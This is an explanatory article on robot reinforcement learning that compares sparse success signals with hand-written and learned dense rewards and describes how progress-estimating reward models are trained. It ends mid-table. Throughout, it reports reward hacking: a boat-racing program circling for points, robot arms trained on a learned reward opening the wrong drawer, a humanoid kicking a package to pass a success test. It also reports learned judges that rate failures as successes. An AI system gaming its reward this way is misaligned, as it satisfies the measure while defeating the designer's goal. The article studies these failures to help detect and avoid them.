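# Replacing a sparse success signal with a learned dense reward in robot reinforcement learning: gains, reward hacking and over-optimisation

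## Sparse, hand-written and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. As the robot repeatedly attempts a task, a program assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total reward. In manipulation, where a robot arm handles objects, the reward that exactly matches the designer's goal often records only whether the task succeeded, such as whether a drawer is open. Such a reward is sparse: it is almost always zero, and a robot that rarely succeeds learns little from it. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step. Engineers have traditionally written dense rewards by hand, but researchers now also train models to estimate progress from camera images and use the estimates as the reward. Some researchers report that robots trained this way learn faster and succeed more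 often than those trained with a hand-written reward. However, the robots can also learn to collect a high score while doing something the designer did not intend.

### The drawer task

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm instructed to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet, both in a simulator and on a real arm. The cabinet's upper drawer was already partly open.

The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of each drawer. A simulator holds the state exactly, but a real robot has only observations from cameras and joint sensors. An *action* is what the robot does at one step, typically a small movement of the gripper plus a command to the fingers. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to actions, and it may include random choice among several actions.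 An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to a time limit. In Luo and colleagues' simulator, an episode lasts 300 steps, and the policy makes 75 decisions, each covering four steps.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 300 steps from now adds only about 0.05 to the return. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.999 per decision, so a reward at the last of the 75 decisions adds about 93% of its full amount to the return. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return, and reinforcement learning searches for policies with a high J. Only the rewards tell the search what the designer intended, so mistakes in them carry over into what the robot learns.

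### Three rewards for one task

The *success signal* is 1 if the middle drawer is at least 54 mm open at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. It correctly records whether the task succeeded, but it is sparse. An episode in which the arm pulled the drawer out by 50 mm gets the same 0 as one in which the arm never moved. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a signal at the end cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier progress. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that practitioners therefore often replace the true measure with a dense reward, which experts usually design by ad hoc trial and error.

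A *hand-written reward* is a formula over the simulator's state. For the drawer, let d be the opening in millimetres and let Φ(d) be d/54, cut off at 0 and 1. One of the rewards that Luo and colleagues used as a control pays the change in this quantity at each decision:

r = Φ(d after) − Φ(d before)

Pulling the drawer from 10 mm to 20 mm adds about 0.19 to the reward, and pushing it back subtracts the same amount. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the final value of Φ minus its starting value, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer. This is close to potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing which policies are best. The formula needs the exact opening, which a simulator provides but a camera does not. It also gives no reward until the drawer moves, so designers often add a term for the distance between gripper and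 handle.

Luo and colleagues' main control, which they call "completion", gives a single reward at the end of the episode, equal to Φ of the final opening. Unlike the success signal, with which it is easily confused, completion is graded. A drawer left at 50 mm receives 0.93, where the success signal would give 0. Methods compared with this control are therefore being compared with feedback richer than one bit.

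A *learned reward* comes from a trained model, called the reward model. The main one in the drawer experiments is Robometer, introduced by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026). Luo and colleagues gave it the written instruction and eight frames from a third-person camera, evenly spaced from the first step to the last. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task had succeeded by the final frame. Because this calculation does not use the drawer's opening in millimetres, the same model can also score video from a real robot, but the score is only as good as the model's interpretation of the images.

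A learned reward can also be sparse. In that experiment, Robometer's score arrives once per episode, just as the success signal would. Robometer also produces a progress score, which estimates how far the task has advanced from 0 at the start to 1 when done. Using this score as the reward at every step gives a learned dense reward. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) produces a dense reward differently, with a model that compares each camera frame with the next and outputs a number between −1 and 1 for how far the task moved forward or back.

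### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from public suites of simulated tasks. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced 50 tasks for a single simulated arm, such as opening a drawer, each with a hand-written reward and a separate test of success. ManiSkill is a family of simulated manipulation tasks, now in its third version. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) used six tasks from the second version, including one in which a one-armed mobile robot opens a cabinet drawer. LIBERO pairs simulated household scenes with written instructions. Liang and colleagues used it for reinforcement-learning ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to find out what that part contributes.

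### Where the learned reward enters training

The phrase "trained with a learned reward" can describe three quite different setups, and papers do not always state which one was used.

The most common reading of the phrase is that the learned reward replaced everything else. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments it did not. They *added* it to the true success signal:

reward = progress from the model + α × success

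The weight α keeps the two terms on comparable scales. Liu and colleagues set it to ten times the largest progress reward in roughly the first 100 episodes, so a success outweighs any single step of apparent progress. The simulator still determines success, and the model's rewards guide the robot until it succeeds.

Training on the learned reward alone is a much harder test. Using the sum of the learned reward and the success reward, Liu and colleagues report nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks within 200,000 steps of interaction. With the learned reward alone and the same number of steps, the robot completed parts of tasks but never a whole one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the very short training, and longer runs might have gone better. Luo and colleagues also trained on Robometer's score alone, and success rose, but their policy had already learned from demonstrations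 and opened the right drawer in 17.2% of episodes before reinforcement learning began.

In the remaining arrangement, a *learned success detector* replaces the true signal, as in Robometer's published training recipe. The recipe applies a penalty at every step, adds the model's progress score, and ends the episode once the model's probability of success passes 0.6. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that this threshold was passed in 73% of real successes and in 89% of the episodes where the robot had opened the upper drawer instead. A detector that accepts the wrong drawer more often than the right one is not an adequate substitute for a true success signal.

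The substitution can be hard to spot in a reward formula. Liu and colleagues remark that a success signal is easy to obtain from human annotation or from a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input), and their formula would look the same in either case. A competent human judge keeps the success term close to the truth but would have to label every episode, and a single training run of Luo and colleagues' drawer policy takes 5,040 episodes. If a vision-language model supplies the success term, both terms of the sum are estimates, and the robot can exploit errors in either.

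### Three measurements that can disagree

The *success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the robot completed the task. Measuring it requires a check independent of the reward model, either the simulator's state or a person watching. The *proxy return* is the return under the reward the robot trained on, called a proxy because training optimises it in place of what the designer wants. A rising proxy return shows only that the learning algorithm is working. The *hand-written return* is the return under the benchmark's own formula. A paper may report it even for a robot that trained on a different reward.

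Success rate and proxy return can move in opposite directions. Luo and colleagues also ran a stacking task, in which the arm must put a red cube on a wooden block while a blue cube lies nearby. One of their learned rewards was LIV, a model that scores how well the last camera frame matches the instruction. In one training run, the starting policy succeeded in 20 of 64 test episodes, with a mean LIV score of −0.170. Training on the simulator's ground truth raised success to 63 of 64 but lowered the LIV score to −0.178. Training on LIV raised the score to −0.163 but cut success to 6 of 64.

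The return from a hand-written reward is no more reliable as a measure of success. Suppose a formula gives between 0 and 10 per step, with 10 for a finished task. A robot that grips a drawer handle and holds still, receiving 6 per step for 300 steps, gets a return of 1,800. A robot that fumbles for 200 steps at 1 per step, then opens the drawer and receives 10 per step for the remaining 100, gets only 1,200 despite succeeding. Yu and colleagues gave every Meta-World task a separate success test for this reason, noting that reward values do not directly indicate how successful a policy is.

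A benchmark can also have more than one hand-written reward. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, traced conflicting published results to two sets of reward formulas, both used under the name Meta-World. For picking up an object and placing it, the older formula gives about 1,200 per step at success and the newer one gives 10. The choice of formulas also affects learning. PaCo, a method for training one policy on several tasks, reached 26.2% success on a set of ten tasks with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. A claim to have beaten Meta-World's own reward is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

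### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The best-known case does not involve a learned reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on the score of a boat-racing game, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) uses the same case to warn that rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based.

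Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal footing, and their example is small enough to check by hand. A robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the owner asks only for the attic, a proxy of [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 on the proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. By the true reward the order is reversed, 1 against 2. A robot that switched from the two rooms to the attic would improve its score and leave the house dirtier. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards *hackable* when some two policies exist that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

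J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Leaving something out does not always do harm. If the owner asks for only the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], no such reversal exists, because the omitted kitchen is worth at most 1 and any gain on the proxy is worth at least that much. Coarse values can also be harmless. With true values of [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy that counts every room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone (2 against 1) when the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5).

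These safe cases depend on the robot having a short list of fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, once the comparison includes every policy that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. No reward model for the drawer will meet that standard. The definition is therefore too strict to separate good reward models from bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. In practice, the risk depends on whether training finds the policies that the two rewards rank differently.

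*Over-optimisation* occurs when continued training on the proxy keeps raising the proxy return but, past some point, makes the true outcome worse. It usually involves reward hacking, but hacking can occur without it. Luo and colleagues observed hacking with and without over-optimisation on the drawer task. When they trained the whole policy on Robometer's score, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. The success rate alone would not have revealed this hacking, which could be detected only by counting upper-drawer openings. In a second set-up, they froze the policy, which generates its actions from random noise, and let training choose only which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. In one such run, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12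 to 4 out of 64, and the robot opened the wrong drawer in 54 of the 60 failed episodes.

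## Deciding whether the success signal is enough

A learned reward takes work to build and can score the robot's behaviour incorrectly. Before adding one, a designer can check whether the robot would learn from the success signal alone. This depends mostly on how often the starting policy succeeds.

### Why rare successes stall learning

Many robot learning algorithms store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from small random samples of it, called mini-batches. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one such algorithm, trains a network called the critic to predict the return that follows each action, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predictions. If every stored reward is 0, the critic has no basis for predicting a higher return for one action than for another.

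Suppose episodes last 100 steps, only the last step of a successful episode carries a reward, and the buffer holds 100,000 steps. If a random policy succeeds once in 1,000 episodes, the buffer holds one rewarded step on average, and 37% of the time it holds none. With mini-batches of 256 steps, the critic trains on a rewarded step about once in 390 updates. If the policy succeeds once in 20 episodes, the buffer holds about 50 rewarded steps, and one mini-batch in eight contains one.

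In the worst case, the number of action sequences an algorithm must try grows exponentially with the length of the task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, consider a task with A possible actions at each of T steps, where exactly one sequence earns a reward. An algorithm may have to try almost all Aᵀ sequences, which is over a million for two actions and 20 steps. If each correct action earns a reward, the difficulty hardly depends on the length. This holds even if the environment adds up those rewards and gives the total only at the end, so the benefit comes from partial credit rather than from receiving rewards early. The graded "completion" reward in the drawer experiments gives this kind of partial credit.

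Laidlaw and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can rely on random attempts for the rest. A dense reward or a better starting policy can shorten it. When they added shaping rewards to simple grid worlds, the predicted and measured changes in learning time correlated at 0.48 for one algorithm and 0.35 for another, so the theory explains only part of the effect. It also covers only deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions, which excludes tasks with a robot arm.

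The form of the sparse reward also matters. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared a reward of 1 at the goal with a penalty of 1 for every step until the goal. They cite Koenig and Simmons (1993), who analysed a simple algorithm whose value estimates all start at zero and found that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but only polynomially under the step penalty. The penalty speeds up learning because it makes actions already tried look worse than untried ones. Sowerby and colleagues confirmed this advantage on a chain of 60 states. On the same chain, adding equal rewards for intermediate subgoals made learning slower than using only a step penalty and a goal reward.

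### Dense and sparse rewards on the same arm

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested the step penalty on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must move its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The task comes in an easy and a hard version, which differ in the size of the target. They specified it in three ways:

| Version | Reward at each step | End of episode | Speed required at target |
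|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding (dense) | Minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it | After 1,000 steps | None |
| Contact (sparse) | 1 inside the target, 0 outside | After 1,000 steps | None |
| Minimum-time (sparse) | −1 | On reaching the target | Near zero |

In the minimum-time version, an arm that runs out of time restarts from a different position with the same target and receives a penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385.

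Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies on each version, using SAC with the same settings. The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat more slowly with the contact reward, and slowest on the minimum-time version, where learning also varied most between runs. But the final minimum-time policies were the best. They reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it for longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained on it in the easy task and beat them in the hard one.

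The minimum-time version also differs in when the episode ends and in the speed it requires, so this result does not show that sparse rewards produce better policies. An arm trained to arrive nearly at rest will tend to stay where it arrives. The guiding and contact policies had not been trained to slow down and struggled to do so when tested on the minimum-time task.

The comparison between the guiding and contact versions is cleaner, because they share an episode length and neither requires a particular speed. When scored by the contact reward, the contact policies did as well as the guiding policies or slightly better, but worse than the minimum-time policies. Most of the minimum-time advantage therefore probably came from the other changes to the task. The contact reward is also less sparse than a single bit per episode, because the arm earns a point for each step it stays on target.

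### The goal-hit test

The experiment's more useful result is a quick way to predict whether learning from a sparse reward will work. Vasan and colleagues ran the untrained policy, which picks random actions, for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. They repeated this with different time limits on Reacher and a task where the robot must get a ball into a cup. Time limits that let the untrained policy reach the goal more often also led to better learning.

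Their rule of thumb is that an average of 10 hits in 20,000 steps is enough. With their buffer and mini-batch sizes, also used above, the buffer again holds about 50 hits, and about one mini-batch in eight contains a hit. The rule is stated in steps, so the success rate it requires per episode depends on episode length. One success in 20 episodes meets it exactly if episodes last 100 steps, but gives only about three hits in 20,000 steps if they last 300, as in the drawer task.

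The time limit is convenient to adjust because changing it does not change the task in the minimum-time version. A longer limit gives a random policy more time to reach the goal, but also more time to get stuck somewhere uninformative. On a real Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, while a limit of 30 seconds gave 7.8.

Vasan and colleagues then used the rule to set up four tasks on real robots, with camera images as input and a reward of −1 per step:

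- The Franka arm moved its wrist camera towards a bean bag.
- A UR5 arm moved its fingertip to a red blob on a screen.
- A wheeled Create robot drove to a green sticky note.
- A small Vector robot searched for its charger.

At the chosen time limits, the initial policies averaged 11 to 19 hits. All four robots learned their tasks from scratch in about 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience, excluding resets and battery charging. On the two arms, Vasan and colleagues also trained policies with a dense reward based on the target's position in the image. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the dense-reward policies, so the large advantage in simulation did not appear on the physical arms.

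These trials support the rule for tasks above the threshold but don't show what happens below it. They also cover only reaching, which a robot sometimes achieves by moving randomly, whereas grasping and assembly are much harder to complete by accident. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained SAC from scratch on 12 ManiSkill tasks for 50 million steps each. With the success signal alone, the robot learned two tasks, pushing a cube and pulling a cube, and succeeded at most 1% of the time on each of the other ten. With the benchmark's hand-written reward, its average success rate over all 12 was 74%. The success signal is therefore useless for tasks like those ten when the policy starts out random.

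### Starting from a pretrained policy

Much current work starts reinforcement learning from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, rather than from a random one. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), Li and colleagues did this with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Their only reward was the success signal. With one demonstration per task, imitation alone gave 48.9% success on the LIBERO benchmark, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%. Imitation alone with 50 demonstrations per task reached 91.0%.

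Li and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm with no replay buffer. It makes a group of attempts from the same starting situation, eight in their case, and favours actions from those that scored above the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from them. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts produces a group with mixed outcomes 0.8% of the time, compared with 34% for one that succeeds once in 20.

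Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on five two-armed tasks. A model given no demonstrations of the tasks had a 0% success rate both before and after reinforcement learning. On a task of picking up two bottles, a model that started at 1.2% reached only 4.3%, while one that had seen more demonstrations started at 29.7% and reached 68.3%. They concluded that a model needs some minimum initial ability for training on the success signal alone to work.

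That minimum varies. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. Training on three of the four task groups also raised success on the fourth, which the model had not yet practised, from 0.4% to 39.0%. Skills learned on easier tasks may therefore produce the first successes on harder ones. Li and colleagues' models did not have this advantage because each was trained on a single task.

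Learning from the success signal can also take many episodes when the starting success rate is high. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained a policy on the simulator's true success signal, starting from a 43.4% success rate on LIBERO. The rate rose by 4.5 percentage points with about 500 episodes and by 15.4 with about 2,500. On the long tasks, it rose by only 2.2 points even with about 2,500 episodes. Li and colleagues list a batch size of 64 with eight attempts each, so a single update would use about as many episodes as Wang and colleagues' smaller training run. Running this many episodes is practical in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot.

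| Success before | Success after | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Five two-armed tasks | *SimpleVLA-RL* |
| 1.2% | 4.3% | Picking up two bottles | *SimpleVLA-RL* |
| 1.6% | 74.4% | LIBERO | *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* |
| 9.4% | 51.6% | Moving a can next to a pot | *SimpleVLA-RL* |
| 29.7% | 68.3% | Picking up two bottles, more demonstrations | *SimpleVLA-RL* |
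| 43.4% | 58.8% | LIBERO, about 2,500 episodes | Wang and colleagues |
| 48.9% | 96.9% | LIBERO | *SimpleVLA-RL* |

Success-only training also works on real robots. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π∗0.6 with a reward much like Vasan and colleagues' minimum-time version. The robot receives a reward of −1 at each step until it succeeds, and a large penalty at the end of a failed episode (*π∗0.6*, 2025). A person or program only has to supply one label per episode.

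*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) compares two grocery-packing policies, each fine-tuned on its own successful episodes. One started with a 60% success rate, collected 20 successful episodes in 28 attempts and improved to 85%. The other started at 20%, needed 82 attempts to collect 20 successes and did not improve. Each success rate comes from only 20 test trials, but both policies learned from the same number of successes, so the starting success rate cannot fully explain the difference. The weaker policy had learned from standard demonstrations and appeared to rely on irrelevant details of the scene.

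### When the starting policy never succeeds

When a robot never succeeds, a dense reward helps only if it draws on information other than the robot's own successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) demonstrates this with a language model on a path-finding puzzle. Two of the methods it tests give credit for intermediate steps based on how often the model succeeds from each point. When the model never succeeded, every estimate was zero and these methods failed like the others. All the methods worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

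*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a model to tell a robot's past successful episodes from its failures and uses the result as a dense reward. Fine-tuning was significantly faster than with the success signal alone, in simulation and on real robots, but this method also needs some successes to begin with.

The information missing from the success signal can come from corrections rather than a reward. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote programs that corrected the robot's failures, and the successful attempts became training data. On two simulated kitchen tasks, this produced an average of 139 successes within 400 attempts per task, while ordinary reinforcement learning produced none.

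### What the success signal leaves out

The success signal is itself a proxy, since it measures the outcome and usually not how the robot achieved it. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, maintaining contact and pushing it to a goal. They trained some policies with Eureka, a method in which a language model writes reward code and revises it using training statistics. These policies passed the benchmark's success test 95% of the time, but they did so by kicking or throwing the package.

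Lee and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-4.1 rate how well the policies followed the instruction, based on videos. The Eureka policies scored 0.29 out of 1. Lee and colleagues' own method, which also uses a vision-language model to watch the robot during reward design, produced policies that scored 0.67 with 100% success. In an early round of reward design, the humanoid already succeeded every time by leaning its torso on the box, so the success rate could not show any of the later improvement.

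The video ratings are not a reliable replacement for the success test. On a basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave a perfect score to policies that never succeeded.

An unexpected method can be acceptable. In the can task, Li and colleagues' demonstrations showed the robot grasping the can, lifting it and placing it by the pot. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues present this as a more efficient solution, and it is one if only the can's final position matters. A designer who objects to pushing has to exclude it in the success test. Some tests already include such conditions. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), pushing the wrong cube counts as a failure, which rules out the kind of wrong-object failure that Robometer rewarded in the drawer task, although the test still does not measure the quality of the motion.

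The success signal must also be accurate. Wang and colleagues trained some policies inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the video that would follow from the robot's actions. A world model has no simulator state, so another model has to judge success. The policy's success rate fell from 43.4% to 31.7% when the judge was a classifier trained on ten demonstrations per group of tasks, but rose from 43.4% to 49.4% when it was an off-the-shelf vision-language model.

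### A decision rule

The evidence supports checking the success test first, then the hit rate:

1. **Watch a sample of episodes that the success test accepts.** If some are unacceptable, tighten the test before training. A dense reward added to a bad test leaves the fault in place.
2. **Count the starting policy's successes.** For a random policy, 20,000 steps are enough to apply Vasan and colleagues' rule. A pretrained policy needs a few hundred episodes, because zero successes in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of 3%, and at least one model has learned from less.
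3. **If successes are common, train on success alone.** This means at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps for a random policy or, very roughly, 10% of episodes for a pretrained one. The remaining argument for a dense reward is speed, as in *Event2Reward* (2026), where a real robot reached its target performance in 15 minutes with a learned reward and about 45 with a sparse one, in a single run of each.
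4. **If successes are rare, try to raise the rate.** The options include a different time limit, more demonstrations and practice on easier tasks. If episodes are cheap, running more of them may be enough. If they are expensive, a dense reward becomes worth its risks.
5. **If there are no successes, bring in outside information.** Demonstrations or corrective programs may supply the first successes. Where they are unavailable or do not work, the robot needs a dense reward, and on a real robot without access to the exact state, that usually means a learned one.

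## Training a reward model that scores progress

To train a model that estimates progress from camera images, researchers need images paired with correct progress values, but outside a simulator nothing records those values. Most methods instead label each frame with its position in a video of a successful attempt, since later frames usually show the task closer to completion.

Zhang and colleagues point out that such labels assume steady progress, whereas a robot may spend a long time lining up a part and then finish quickly. Videos of successful attempts also give the model no examples of failure, although most of a robot's early attempts fail. The main methods differ in how they deal with these two problems.

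### The time between two frames

TimeRewarder learns from videos of successful attempts and needs no record of the robot's actions. Liu and colleagues supplied 100 videos for each Meta-World task. From a video of T frames, the model takes two frames, numbered u and v, and predicts how far apart they are as a signed fraction of the video:

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, frames 20 and 23 give d = 3/100 = 0.03. The same frames in reverse order give −0.03.

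Reversed pairs serve as examples of failure. A video of a drawer opening, played backwards, shows the drawer closing, and the model learns from the negative labels to score lost progress below zero. Liu and colleagues call this implicit negative sampling because nobody has to record a failure.

During robot training, the model compares only neighbouring frames, which often look almost identical. Liu and colleagues therefore favour short gaps when sampling training pairs, choosing a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In the 101-frame video, neighbours then make up 19% of the training pairs, compared with 2% if both frames were picked at random.

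The model does not output d directly. It divides the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins and outputs a probability for each. The training target, called two-hot, puts all its weight on the two bins nearest to d, in proportions that average to d. If the centre of each bin represents its value, 0.03 lies between the bins at −0.05 and 0.05. The target is then 0.2 on the lower bin and 0.8 on the upper one:

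0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.03

The training loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the target. The predicted score is the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

For neighbouring frames in this video, d is 0.01, and the target puts weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the two middle bins. One step backwards reverses those weights, and standing still gives 0.5 and 0.5. The reward for a single step therefore depends on a small shift in probability between these two bins.

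An image encoder, pretrained to match pictures with captions, processes each of the two frames separately, and one further layer converts the results into a probability for each bin. Liu and colleagues also tried training data that takes less effort to collect on three tasks. Training on one robot video and 20 videos of people doing the task worked much better than training on either source alone.

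### What each part of TimeRewarder contributes

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and trained robots with the resulting rewards, using eight runs per version.

| Change | Tasks where success fell | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | Pushing a kettle with a stick, basketball | Failed grasps count as partial progress |
| No preference for short gaps | Pushing a kettle with a stick, opening a window | The model misses small changes |
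| Predicting d directly, without bins | Basketball, removing a nut from a peg | Scores blur brief decisive moments, such as lifting the ball |

The number of bins made little difference. Three other designs did worse than the full method: predicting a single frame's position in the video, comparing every frame with the first one, and putting shuffled frames back in order. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with one trained from scratch, success fell, but TimeRewarder still beat the two competing methods they retrained the same way. Its advantage over them therefore does not depend on pretraining.

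Liu and colleagues added reversed pairs to PROGRESSOR, a competing method that estimates where a frame lies between a start frame and a goal frame. This helped with closing a window and opening a drawer, but PROGRESSOR remained well behind on basketball and the kettle task, so reversed pairs are not the whole explanation either.

The explanations in the table are plausible, but the ablations measured the robots' success, not the scores the models gave to failed grasps. Liu and colleagues did plot the scores for one successful and one failed attempt at each of two tasks. In the failed window attempt, the robot made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. Two competing models scored this as progress, but TimeRewarder did not. Two selected failures are too few to show how often TimeRewarder scores such cases correctly.

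### When different moments look the same

TimeRewarder has trouble with tasks in which the robot moves back and forth. In Liu and colleagues' example, a robot reaches towards a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and withdraws its hand. The hand passes through the same position on the way out as on the way in. If the two images are identical, a model that scores single frames must give them the same value, and training pushes that value towards the average.

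Suppose the attempt has six frames and the second and fifth look the same. Their true distances from the end are 4 steps and 1 step, so the model learns 2.5 for both. If the reward is the fall in estimated distance, the robot receives:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True steps remaining | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated steps remaining | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
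| Reward on reaching the frame | – | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

Every step in this attempt is correct and should earn +1, but two are penalised because of a problem called *visual aliasing*. TimeRewarder compares two frames, which does not remove the problem. Going from frame 2 to frame 3 is one step forward and going from frame 5 to frame 3 is two steps back, but the two pairs look the same. If both pairs have equal weight in training, the model learns their average, −0.5, for a correct step.

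Liu and colleagues propose giving the reward model a series of recent frames instead of one, so that it can distinguish moments that look alike in a single frame. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short series helps little if the event that distinguishes the moments happened before the series began. For example, a robot packing several similar objects makes almost the same movement for the first as for the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend that models keep a compact record of which subtasks are complete.

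### Adding the instruction

TimeRewarder has no input for an instruction, so each new task needs its own videos and its own model. An earlier method scores a video against a written instruction, which lets one model cover many tasks. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, trained it with a contrastive loss. Given a batch of videos with captions, the model computes a score S for every combination of video and caption. For video i with its own caption, the loss is

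−log( exp S(i, i) / Σⱼ exp S(i, j) )

where j runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss is small when the video's own caption scores well above the others. A matching term does the same for each caption across the videos.

This loss alone says little about progress within a video, so Alakuijala and colleagues added a penalty whenever the score falls during a successful attempt:

α × Σₜ max(0, Sₜ − Sₜ₊₁)

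Here Sₜ is the score of the video up to frame t, and α is 33. If the scores over four frames are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, only the fall from 0.4 to 0.3 counts, and the penalty is 33 × 0.1 = 3.3. A pause adds no penalty, whereas a label based on time requires the score to rise steadily. A score that never changed would also add no penalty, so the contrastive loss has to separate success from failure.

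A model trained with the contrastive loss can often match a caption to a video by checking which objects are present, whatever the robot does with them. To test for this, Alakuijala and colleagues built 19 simulated scenes in which the robot reached for different objects from the same starting point, and only one choice was correct. Processing the caption together with the frames, instead of summarising each separately and comparing the summaries, raised the share of scenes in which the correct video scored highest from 60.0% to 80.0%. Adding the penalty for falling scores raised it to 88.4%. The evidence for the penalty is weaker, because the 8.4-point gain amounts to fewer than two scenes and the reported error ranges overlap.

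Alakuijala and colleagues also included failures in their Meta-World data, which had 2,000 successful videos and 1,600 failed ones. They produced the failures by replacing the demonstrator's action with a random one 70% of the time. The failed videos had no captions of their own and served only as negative examples for the captions of successful videos.

### A five-point rubric

The general-purpose models of 2026 start from vision-language models, whose pretraining already covers a wide range of objects and instructions. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-VL, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score the end of an episode on this scale:

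| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Lee and colleagues chose RoboReward's five-level progress scale after comparing three learned rewards in simulation. Robots learned almost as fast from a model's continuous or five-level progress score as from the true success signal, but much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure. The researchers preferred five levels to a continuous score because people can apply them more consistently. RoboReward gives one score per episode, so its output is graded but not dense.

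Most of its videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. All the demonstrations that Lee and colleagues used were successes and would score 5. They created lower-scoring examples in two ways:

- **Changing the instruction.** For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might write "clean the pot on the stove", which the robot has not done at all, or an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which it has partly done.
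- **Cutting the video short.** The instruction stays the same, but the video ends before the robot finishes.

A vision-language model then checked the new examples and discarded those whose scores did not fit the rubric. Lee and colleagues also added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score the results. The full training set has 45,072 examples.

To find out which examples mattered, they retrained the 4-billion-parameter model on less data and measured its average distance from the correct score:

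| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
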